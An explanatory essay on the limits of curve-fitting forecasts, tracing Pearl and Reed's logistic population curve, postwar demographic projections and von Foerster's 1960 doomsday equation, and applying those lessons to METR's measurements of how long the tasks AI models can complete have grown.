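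The next table compares the curve with later censuses, using counts from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. (The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which together had under a million people in 1960.)

| Year | Curve, millions | Census, millions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +3.5% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.8% |
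| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11.2% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17.4% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34.4% |

The curve's forecasts were excellent for forty years. But the country's population passed the predicted ceiling in about 1967, and by 2000 it was 84 million above it.

The good result for 1950 was partly luck, because unusually low growth in the 1930s and unusually high growth in the 1940s roughly cancelled out. The problem was visible in the percentage growth rate before it was visible in the total. By 1950 the total was still within 2% of Pearl and Reed's curve, but the growth rate had already doubled from its 1930s level. The curve implied that the rate would fall from 1.1% a year in the 1930s to 0.7% in the 1950s, but it rose from 0.7% to 1.7%.

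More data didn't improve the forecast at first. In 1940 Pearl and colleagues refitted the curve to all sixteen censuses and got a lower ceiling of 184 million. They declined to say whether the old or the new curve would forecast 1950 better. The old one did, because the new curve's forecast of 143.8 million was too low. Texas A&M University's fit to the censuses up to 2000 puts the ceiling at 442.5 million.

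### Why a close fit proved so little

Pearl and Reed had themselves warned in 1920 that fitting a curve to data can't demonstrate the law behind the change. They thought their own approach was better because it started from a hypothesis. They argued that growth in a limited area should depend on the number of people already there and on how much of the area's capacity to support people was still unused.

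But the United States was not a limited area for much of the period. Its territory more than tripled between 1790 and 1860, and millions of people arrived from abroad. *Forecasts of the Population of the United States 1945-1975* (Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel, 1947) attributes the sharp slowdown in growth after the early 1920s to immigration restrictions, lower birth rates and a less favourable age mix. Growth did not slow because Americans were running out of land. Each of the three causes could reverse without any change in the country's resources, and some soon did.

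The logistic equation is easier to justify in a laboratory, where an experimenter fixes the size of the bottle and the supply of food, so crowding does stop the growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) note in *Doomsday* that it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. They proposed a very different formula for world population, one that reaches infinity in 2026. It fits about two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of around 7%, so a forecaster can't choose the right kind of curve just by how closely it fits the past.

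Pearl and Reed expected a population to stay on its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of its growth. If there was, they would fit a new curve. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a forecaster can treat any large miss as evidence that conditions have changed. According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, Pearl and Reed also suggested that a population might follow a series of logistic curves with different ceilings, moving to a new curve before it reached the ceiling of the old one. With enough curves, a forecaster could describe almost any population history but still could not predict when the next curve would begin.

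### Forecasts that growth would stop

Many demographers reached similar conclusions without a logistic curve. In 1925 Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka of the Metropolitan Life insurance company showed how to combine birth and death rates with a population's age structure. American birth rates were low and falling, and the large number of young adults hid how low they were. Once those adults grew old, deaths would overtake births. By 1938 an official board had declared that the United States was on the way to a "mature population", according to *Predicting a “Mature Population”* (2015). *Population projections 50 years into the future are fantasy* quotes a 1930 article that said there would "certainly" be no more than 185 million Americans in 2000.

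Warren Thompson and P.K. Whelpton made the best-known American forecasts, projecting births, deaths and migration separately. In late 1942, they prepared forecasts for a government planning board that put the population in April 1945 at between 137.3 and 137.7 million. The actual figure was about 139.3 million, which was about 1.5 million above the top of a range 0.4 million wide.

Whelpton and colleagues then prepared new forecasts for the Census Bureau. In the medium series, the population peaks at 164.6 million around 1990 and then slowly declines. The low series peaks at under 152 million in about 1970.

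The most influential projections of world population came from Frank Notestein, director of Princeton's Office of Population Research. *The Projection Problem* (Wyman, 2003) compares his 1945 projections for 2000 with the actual figures.

| Forecast | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States in 1970, Census Bureau medium series (1947) | 160 million | 203 million |
| United States in 1970, highest Census Bureau series (1947) | 177 million | 203 million |
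| United States in 2000, Census Bureau medium series (1947) | 163 million | 281 million |
| North America in 2000, Notestein (1945) | 176 million | 306 million |
| World in 2000, Notestein (1945) | 3.3 billion | 6.1 billion |

The Census Bureau had published several series to show users the uncertainty, but by 1950 the population was already above all of them. The same happened to the Social Security Administration, which prepared four projections in 1946. Demographers writing for The Society Pages (2025) found that even the highest was below the actual 1950 population.

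### The baby boom

The American forecasts failed mainly because of births. Campbell calculates in *The Expected Growth of Population in the United States* that even the Census Bureau's high series had 18% too few births for 1945–49 and 27% too few for 1950–54. Immigration mattered much less at first. The medium series assumed no immigration, and its figure for 1975 was more than 50 million too low. Adding 300,000 immigrants a year would have raised that figure by only about 11 million.

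Whelpton and colleagues had seen the beginning of the boom. By April 1945 there were a million more children under five than in the highest earlier forecast. But birth rates had been falling for generations, and a brief rise during a war looked like an interruption, so they assumed in their medium series that the decline would resume.

Campbell attributes most of the boom to timing. Many couples had put off marriage and children during the depression and the war, then had them once times improved. Meanwhile, younger women were marrying and having children earlier, so both groups were having babies in the same years. The birth rates of the 1930s had been a poor guide to how many children women would eventually have, just as a single year's total fertility rate can be today.

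Families also became somewhat larger. Among women who married and lived to middle age, the average number of children had fallen from about 4.4 for those born in the early 1870s to 2.4 for those born in 1906–10. But Campbell and colleagues interviewed wives aged 18 to 39 in 1955 and concluded that the youngest would average about three.

That was a good guess for those women, but Campbell's group also assumed that later generations would do the same. The group's medium forecast for 2000 was 312 million Americans, or about 302 million without an adjustment for people the census had missed. The 302 million figure was about 7% too high, and the error would have been larger if immigration had stayed as low as the group assumed. The Census Bureau's forecasts were also too high. According to Wyman, the population in 1975 was below the lowest forecast the Bureau had made four years earlier.

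### Falling deaths in poorer countries

The baby boom explains little of the error in Notestein's world forecast. His figure was 2.8 billion too low, and North America accounted for only 130 million of that. Most of the unexpected growth was in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where death rates fell much faster than he had allowed for.

In Europe, death rates had fallen gradually over more than a century. After the Second World War, poorer countries could adopt vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides against malarial mosquitoes within a few years, long before most of their people had small families. Life expectancy worldwide rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 66 in 2000.

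If a country has 40 births and 30 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, its population grows by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. If deaths fall to 15 and births don't change, the population grows by 2.5% a year and doubles in about 28 years. Notestein's figures implied that world population would grow by an average of about 0.7% a year from 1945 to 2000, but the actual average was about 1.9%.

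Notestein understood the demographic transition well, and described births and deaths as responding to "rather well-known factors", some of them partly predictable. But knowing that deaths would fall before births was not enough to forecast the total population, because the size of the increase depended on how long the gap between births and deaths lasted.

### Reading a ceiling from early data

Even if a population follows a logistic curve, early counts contain very little information about its ceiling. The next table shows two curves that start at 1 with r = 0.03, or 3% a year. One has a ceiling of 20 and the other a ceiling of 200.

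| Year | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 2.29 | 2.44 | 1.07 |
| 60 | 4.83 | 5.90 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 1.78 |
| 150 | 16.5 | 62.3 | 3.77 |

After 30 years the sizes are only about 6% apart, even though one ceiling is ten times the other. After 150 years they differ nearly fourfold.

In practice the problem is worse, because the forecaster doesn't know r either. If r is 0.0324 instead of 0.03, the curve with a ceiling of 20 also reaches 2.44 in year 30, and the two curves stay within 1% of each other throughout those 30 years. A census would have to be extremely accurate to distinguish them. Yet by year 150, one curve is still more than three times as high as the other.

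*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data reveal a lot about the growth term in the equation but almost nothing about the term that slows growth. It also describes curves that are perfectly exponential up to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Even unlimited perfect measurements taken before that point would not reveal the ceiling.

The errors are also systematic. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted curves tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Pearl and Reed's curve fits this pattern closely. Their 1919 calculations put the inflection point in 1914 and the ceiling at 2.1 times the population in the last census they used. Verhulst's ceiling for Belgium was also a little over twice the population at the time.

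The same bias affects forecasts of other quantities. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have kept predicting an imminent peak, but production has continued to rise. A paper from July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million, and within about a year the count was at least ten times as high.

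Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound if there is reason to think the slowing force grows at least in proportion to size. If that force appears early and then levels off, the estimate could instead be too high.

### What does help

Data from beyond the inflection point make the ceiling much easier to estimate. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated ceiling was unstable until about the time new cases peaked. After that, each new observation gave more information about the ceiling and less about the initial growth rate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise reports an extremely wide range of possible ceilings when the data cover only the early and middle parts of the curve.

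A slowdown that looks like an inflection point can turn out to be temporary. Annual US population growth peaked at 1.84 million people in the early 1920s, fell by more than half by the early 1930s, and then averaged 2.8 million in the 1950s. A curve refitted to data through 1940, 26 years past Pearl and Reed's inflection point, still had a ceiling almost 100 million below the population of 2000. Late data can locate the ceiling of the curve a population has been following, but the population may not stay on that curve.

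For that, a forecaster needs independent knowledge of what sets the ceiling. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are. In a simple model where everyone mixes at random and each infected person would at first infect three others, an epidemic stops growing once two thirds of the population has become immune. Both limits come from how infection works, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate them from the number of cases so far. (In a new epidemic, the number each person infects is itself uncertain.)

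Knowing just one part of the mechanism can also help. Sandberg and colleagues simulated 500 sets of five noisy measurements from a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. But the individual estimates were slightly more scattered when the growth rate was known, so anyone with a single set of data would gain less than these averages suggest.

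Nobody has found a comparable fixed limit for human population, and the limit set by food supply has kept moving. In AI, a test marked out of 100 has an obvious maximum score, but the length of the tasks a model can complete has no known maximum, so anyone fitting an S-curve to it has to estimate one from the data.

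## The length of tasks AI can do: exponential or S-curve

In early 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to AI's time horizon and, like Pearl and Reed, had to estimate the ceiling from the data. They questioned the trend in METR's chart, which is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart constantly, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much office work.

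### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers start with a set of tasks that a program can score automatically. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* used 170 of them. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program 30 times faster at testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

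Next, skilled professionals attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. For the 2025 study, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary mean does.

Models then attempt the same tasks, now six times each, with software tools and a limit on time and tokens. METR's staff check the runs for cheating. For each model they fit a logistic curve, which here links success to task length instead of size to time:

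p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task, 26% for an eight-hour task and 9% for a 40-hour task.

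These are averages over tasks that differ a lot. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

ln h = a + b × date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2 / b. METR fits the logistic curve in the previous step to each model separately, so the curve doesn't build a slowdown into the trend.

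### Faster growth since 2024

The best model in the 2025 study that produced the seven-month doubling time was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Growth has been faster since then. The 2024 and 2025 figures in the next table come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

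| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9× |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5× |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10× |

The exact figures are uncertain because the shorter periods contain few models and METR has changed its tasks. But the growth rate has roughly doubled in logarithmic terms, whereas on an S-curve the percentage growth rate would have fallen.

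The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, which added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Only about two more doublings separate 40 hours from 167 hours. At the current pace, models would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, well before the range METR gave in 2025.

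METR also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

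AI research involves choosing what to investigate as well as writing code, so both kinds of task bear on whether AI can automate it. The 3.6-month doubling time is evidence about work with checkable answers, but it doesn't show how fast AI's judgement is improving.

### An S-curve with a ceiling of a few hours

METR's researchers had rejected an S-curve because they saw no sign of growth slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that this conclusion was premature. The paper fits an S-curve with an adjustable ceiling to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, about eight months before the paper was finished.

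They also built a two-part model. It treats a model's horizon as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from the training that makes it a reasoning model:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and both parts follow an S-curve over time. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The researchers also tried replacing the S-curves in the two-part model with exponentials and with flexible curves called splines.

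They compared the fits by averaging the squared difference between predicted and measured horizons. The last column below gives the square root of that average, a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model, splines | 512 | 23 |
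| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The comparison is biased towards the single S-curve, which seems to fit the data far better than the alternatives. All the errors are *in-sample*: the researchers scored each curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it, so a good score doesn't show that a curve can predict how the next model will do.

Squaring the errors in minutes also makes the score depend almost entirely on the longest horizons. Predicting 120 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137 adds 289 to the sum of squares. Predicting one minute for an early model with a horizon of six seconds adds less than 1, even though the prediction is ten times too high. A curve can therefore get an excellent score by passing close to a few recent models, even if it badly misses the early ones.

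METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a tenfold miss counts the same for every model. The single S-curve minimises the error shown in the table, which gives it an unfair advantage over METR's line. The two-part exponential model in the last row shows how much the choice of what to fit matters. It can reproduce a plain exponential if the reasoning boost is set to zero, yet its error is eight times that of METR's exponential because the researchers fitted it to success on individual tasks, not to the horizons.

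Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They offer the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not proof of a plateau, and accept that exponential growth might continue.

Later models provide a fairer test. The paper doesn't state the fitted ceiling, but it can be estimated because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The curve was therefore probably at around 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Even with a generous allowance for error, the ceiling is below five hours.

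| Model | METR's estimate published | Horizon | Compared with a 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 0.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 1.4× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 3.5× |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 h | 12× |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 that was already above the ceiling when Ge and colleagues finished their paper, but it was too uncertain to be conclusive. The next estimate, for Opus 4.6, was stronger evidence because even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. METR revised its tasks between these estimates, so they aren't strictly comparable, but no revision on record is nearly large enough to explain a twelvefold gap.

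The two-part model did better, but its forecast also seems to have been too low. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when seven-month doublings from GPT-5's horizon would have reached a little under 7 hours. In the model, the reasoning boost was about half complete by then and basic ability had almost levelled off, so the forecast horizon could roughly double again at most, to about 13 hours, or a third of a working week.

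The S-curve failed in the same way as many S-curves fitted to populations. Its inflection point was near the end of the data, and its ceiling was not far above the latest values. METR's exponential, which doubled every seven months, was also too low for 2026, but by a much smaller factor.

### How successive S-curves can look exponential

The two-part model rests on an idea that survives its failed forecast. Ge and colleagues proved that multiplying several S-curves together can give a long period of rapid growth, even though each curve levels off. Their theorem concerns k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

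f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between inflection points. The theorem divides the growth of f into three periods:

- Before the first inflection point, f grows roughly like e^(kx), which is exponential.
- Between the first and the last, it grows roughly like exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²).
- After the last, it stays between 1/4 and 1.

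When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. If three technologies each contribute 30% a year at first, combined growth is 90% a year. It falls to 60% when one technology levels off, to 30% when a second does, and to zero when the third does.

So growth in the middle period is still fast, but its percentage rate keeps falling. On METR's logarithmic chart, the curve would gradually flatten. The line stays straight only if new technologies keep replacing the ones that have levelled off. Suppose each new training method raises the horizon tenfold over two years and then adds nothing more. If a new method arrived every two years, the horizon would grow tenfold every two years indefinitely, and the separate methods would show up only as slight waves in the line.

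Reasoning is the obvious example. OpenAI released its first reasoning model around the time some researchers thought progress from larger models was running out. In the fitted two-part model, basic ability reaches its inflection point only ten weeks after that release.

Someone who extends METR's line is therefore assuming that improvements will keep arriving as they have since 2019, while someone who fits a fixed number of S-curves is assuming that they won't. The horizons alone can't show which assumption is right, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology. Pearl and Reed's series of logistic curves had the same weakness.

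The average rate of progress since 2019 is a much more reliable guide if it came from hundreds of small improvements in data, software and training than if it came from two big breakthroughs, which would be weak evidence that a third will come in time to continue the trend. Ge and colleagues note that their two parts could be split further, but outsiders know too little about the leading models to do it.

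### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasters who extended the exponential also made errors, in both directions. In August 2025, Greenblatt revisited arguments that companies would scale up reinforcement learning so quickly that horizons might already have reached eight hours. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

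By January 2026 the errors had changed direction. Cotra soon thought the January forecast of 24 hours was much too low, partly because of the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 and partly because of the model's results on individual tasks. METR's test contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

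Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), projects that would have taken people weeks or months. The projects were unusually well specified and the results weren't perfect, but the agents had done more than a 12-hour horizon would suggest. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

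METR's November figure of about a working week supports that revision. It is at the top of Cotra's original range of 15 to 40 hours and about twice the simple projection. Cotra had adjusted the projection in the right direction, but not by enough.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecast early in the year that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that a company could expand reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing budget while such training used only a small share of its computing power, but not once that share was large.

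For example, suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 35-fold a year. After that, the share could at most double, to 100%, and growth would slow to about fivefold a year.

The forecast's arithmetic is sound, but the slowdown it predicts hasn't appeared yet. METR's latest doubling time is as short as the one that prompted the forecast, and its study of Anthropic also found faster progress, as Mowshowitz reported. The forecast still has a year left, and it depends on a share of compute that the leading companies don't publish. The companies may not have reached the limit, or other improvements may have offset it.

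### What the hours measure

Critics of METR's chart have often objected that it depends on very few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* complains that people drew conclusions about research priorities and US-China rivalry from just 14 samples. In one of its examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and the curve was fitted to both results.

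METR responded by adding long tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the upper end of the range from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others.

Measuring how long people take on long tasks requires many hours of expert work. If three experts each attempted 30 month-long tasks, they would need about 15,000 hours, six times the total for the 2025 study. Many attempts would also fail. In one group of 558 attempts in that study, only 286 succeeded. And if models' horizon continues to double every 3.6 months, it would grow by about a fifth while the experts did one month of work.

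To test how much these errors affect the trend, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

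An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves METR's line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 either way would turn a 40-hour horizon into anything from 17 to 92 hours, but at the current rate of growth it would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length. That could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

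The choice of statistical model can also affect long horizons more than short ones. In a March note, METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fit lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% change is about a third of a doubling, far too small to create or remove the growth of the past two years.

A doubling is harder to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the earlier growth easier, but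 leading models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by early 2025, so it can't explain why growth has been so fast since then.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more fundamental objection that AI capability has no natural scale. A one-degree rise in temperature is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but moving from a one-hour to a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily as big an improvement as moving from one week to two. Test scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. If Lewis is right, the question of whether capability "really" grows exponentially has no answer, because the same progress would have a different shape on a different scale.

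This objection is strong against claims such as "5,000 times more capable" but much weaker against forecasts of specific events. Whether a model can complete half of a given set of month-long projects by 2028 doesn't depend on the scale of the chart. Human hours also have a practical meaning, since they are what an employer would otherwise pay for.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are better defined than the work in most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they require little prior context. METR has always warned that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's full day of work.

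Naam tried to measure the difference by converting models' scores on a general index into METR-style horizons at 80% success. This conversion produced the 33-fold gap with OpenAI's own research and the 41-fold gap with Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

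The larger ratios are less convincing because they compare the companies' figures with the best models available, while the ratios of 33 and 41 compare estimates for the same models. The 26.7-hour figure is also a conversion from other tests. METR found in 2025 that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that still held in November, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about 8 hours at 80%, or about 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

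A fortyfold gap is still very large, but part of it may come from whose time is counted. METR times people who are new to a project. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's figure reflects the time its own experienced researchers would need, accounting for familiarity alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

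Critics have also suggested that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length can't be completed as written, even a perfect model would succeed less than 80% of the time at any length, so it would have no 80% time horizon. The 50% horizon would be less sensitive to impossible tasks.

For forecasts, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means that ordinary research work lags behind METR's tasks by about 18 months. If the internal horizon grows more slowly, the lag gets longer every year. In 2025 METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or changing conditions. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them about as fast as on the less messy ones. Naam's OpenAI figures suggest that the gap is growing, but they cover only four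 months. A year or two of such figures would be better evidence about jobs than any extension of METR's chart.

### A bend in ability or a ceiling in the test

On most tests, progress must eventually look like an S-curve, because no model can score above 100%. When most models score near the maximum, researchers call the test *saturated*. The next table applies METR's logistic formula, with β = 0.8, to a test made up only of eight-hour tasks. The model's horizon doubles from each row to the next.

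| Model's horizon | Score on eight-hour tasks | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16% | |
| 2 hours | 25% | 9 points |
| 4 hours | 36% | 12 points |
| 8 hours | 50% | 14 points |
| 16 hours | 64% | 14 points |
| 32 hours | 75% | 12 points |
| 64 hours | 84% | 9 points |
| 128 hours | 90% | 6 points |

The score rises faster and faster until it reaches 50%, then more and more slowly, even though the horizon grows at a constant percentage rate. An analyst who saw only the scores could easily conclude that AI progress was levelling off.

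METR's chart avoids this, because a horizon has no maximum. METR can still run out of hard enough tasks, but then the estimates become very uncertain instead of flat. If a model succeeds on nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so a slightly better result can move the estimate by many hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Broken tasks can also make the estimated horizon too short. If one long task in ten is broken, even a perfect model will fail a tenth of the long tasks.

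Researchers have to test models on harder tasks to find out whether a slowdown comes from the models or from the test. If the old test was the problem, successive models will differ widely on the new one, but if ability is levelling off, they will score about the same as each other on both. METR's November update did this by adding longer tasks, and growth in the length of tasks models could do remained fast.

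Other tests give some support. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of early data for comparison. It warns that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are harder to check.

A test can also be too hard to show progress. When none of the AI-designed evaluations is useful to METR's researchers, a model that is close to producing a good one gets the same result as one that is far from it. The November results therefore can't show whether judgement is improving slowly or quickly. To find out, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same set of easier judgement tasks, on which some models succeed and others fail.

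## The 1960 equation that predicted infinite population in 2026

Anyone who fits an S-curve assumes that growth will slow as the quantity gets larger. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, assumed instead that human population growth speeds up as the population gets larger. Their paper in *Science* predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. For more than thirty years, the actual population was close to their equation's predictions and usually a little ahead of them.

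### From cooperation to infinity

Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that crowding usually slows the growth of animal populations, because animals compete for food and attract predators. They thought people might be different because people can communicate. In the terms of game theory, the mathematical study of strategy, animals of one species mostly play against each other. People can form coalitions until they act almost as one player whose opponent is nature. A larger coalition might be more effective, so the growth rate could rise with population:

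growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

N is the population and a is a constant. The constant k sets the strength of the effect. If k is 1, twice as many people grow at twice the percentage rate, and if k is larger, the effect is weaker. Multiplying the growth rate by N gives the yearly increase:

dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

Collecting the terms in N on one side and integrating gives:

k × N^(−1/k) = a × (t₀ − t)

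The right side falls steadily and reaches zero at the date t₀. The left side can reach zero only if N is infinite. Rearranging gives the population at any earlier date:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here K stands for (k/a)^k. With k = 1, this is the hyperbolic formula from the first section. The three researchers called t₀ "doomsday".

### Twenty-four estimates

They collected estimates of world population from encyclopaedias, almanacs and earlier scholars, and dropped any that seemed to copy another. That left 24, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They then chose the three constants that made the squared errors as small as possible:

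- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

Since k is almost exactly 1, the fitted growth rate is nearly proportional to population.

The fitted date falls in mid-November 2026, but the margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), the *New York Times* reported that von Foerster searched this range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

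Even the margin of 5.5 years was too narrow, because it assumed that population follows the equation. *End of the world in 2026?*, an explainer with an interactive version of the model, points out that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The estimates showed that growth had accelerated, but they couldn't determine the date of the doomsday.

The researchers were reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, measured in years. The extrapolation is much larger when measured in doublings, because their formula has population doubling about five times between the year 1 and 1958 and an unlimited number of times in the next 69 years.

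"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The error shrinks mainly because the date is getting closer, not because the evidence was closing in on a real date. In each case, the error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time remaining.

The formula also underestimates ancient populations. It gives about 95 million people in the year 1, while modern estimates range from roughly 170 million to 300 million. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used reconstructions going back to 10,000 BCE and found that the formula's shape fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth was also accelerating before 1700, but much more gradually.

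### Ahead of schedule

The table compares the formula's values for 1 January of each year with the actual population. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the latest actual figure, which is for October.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 34 years |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 14 years |
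| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.5 years |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 5 months |

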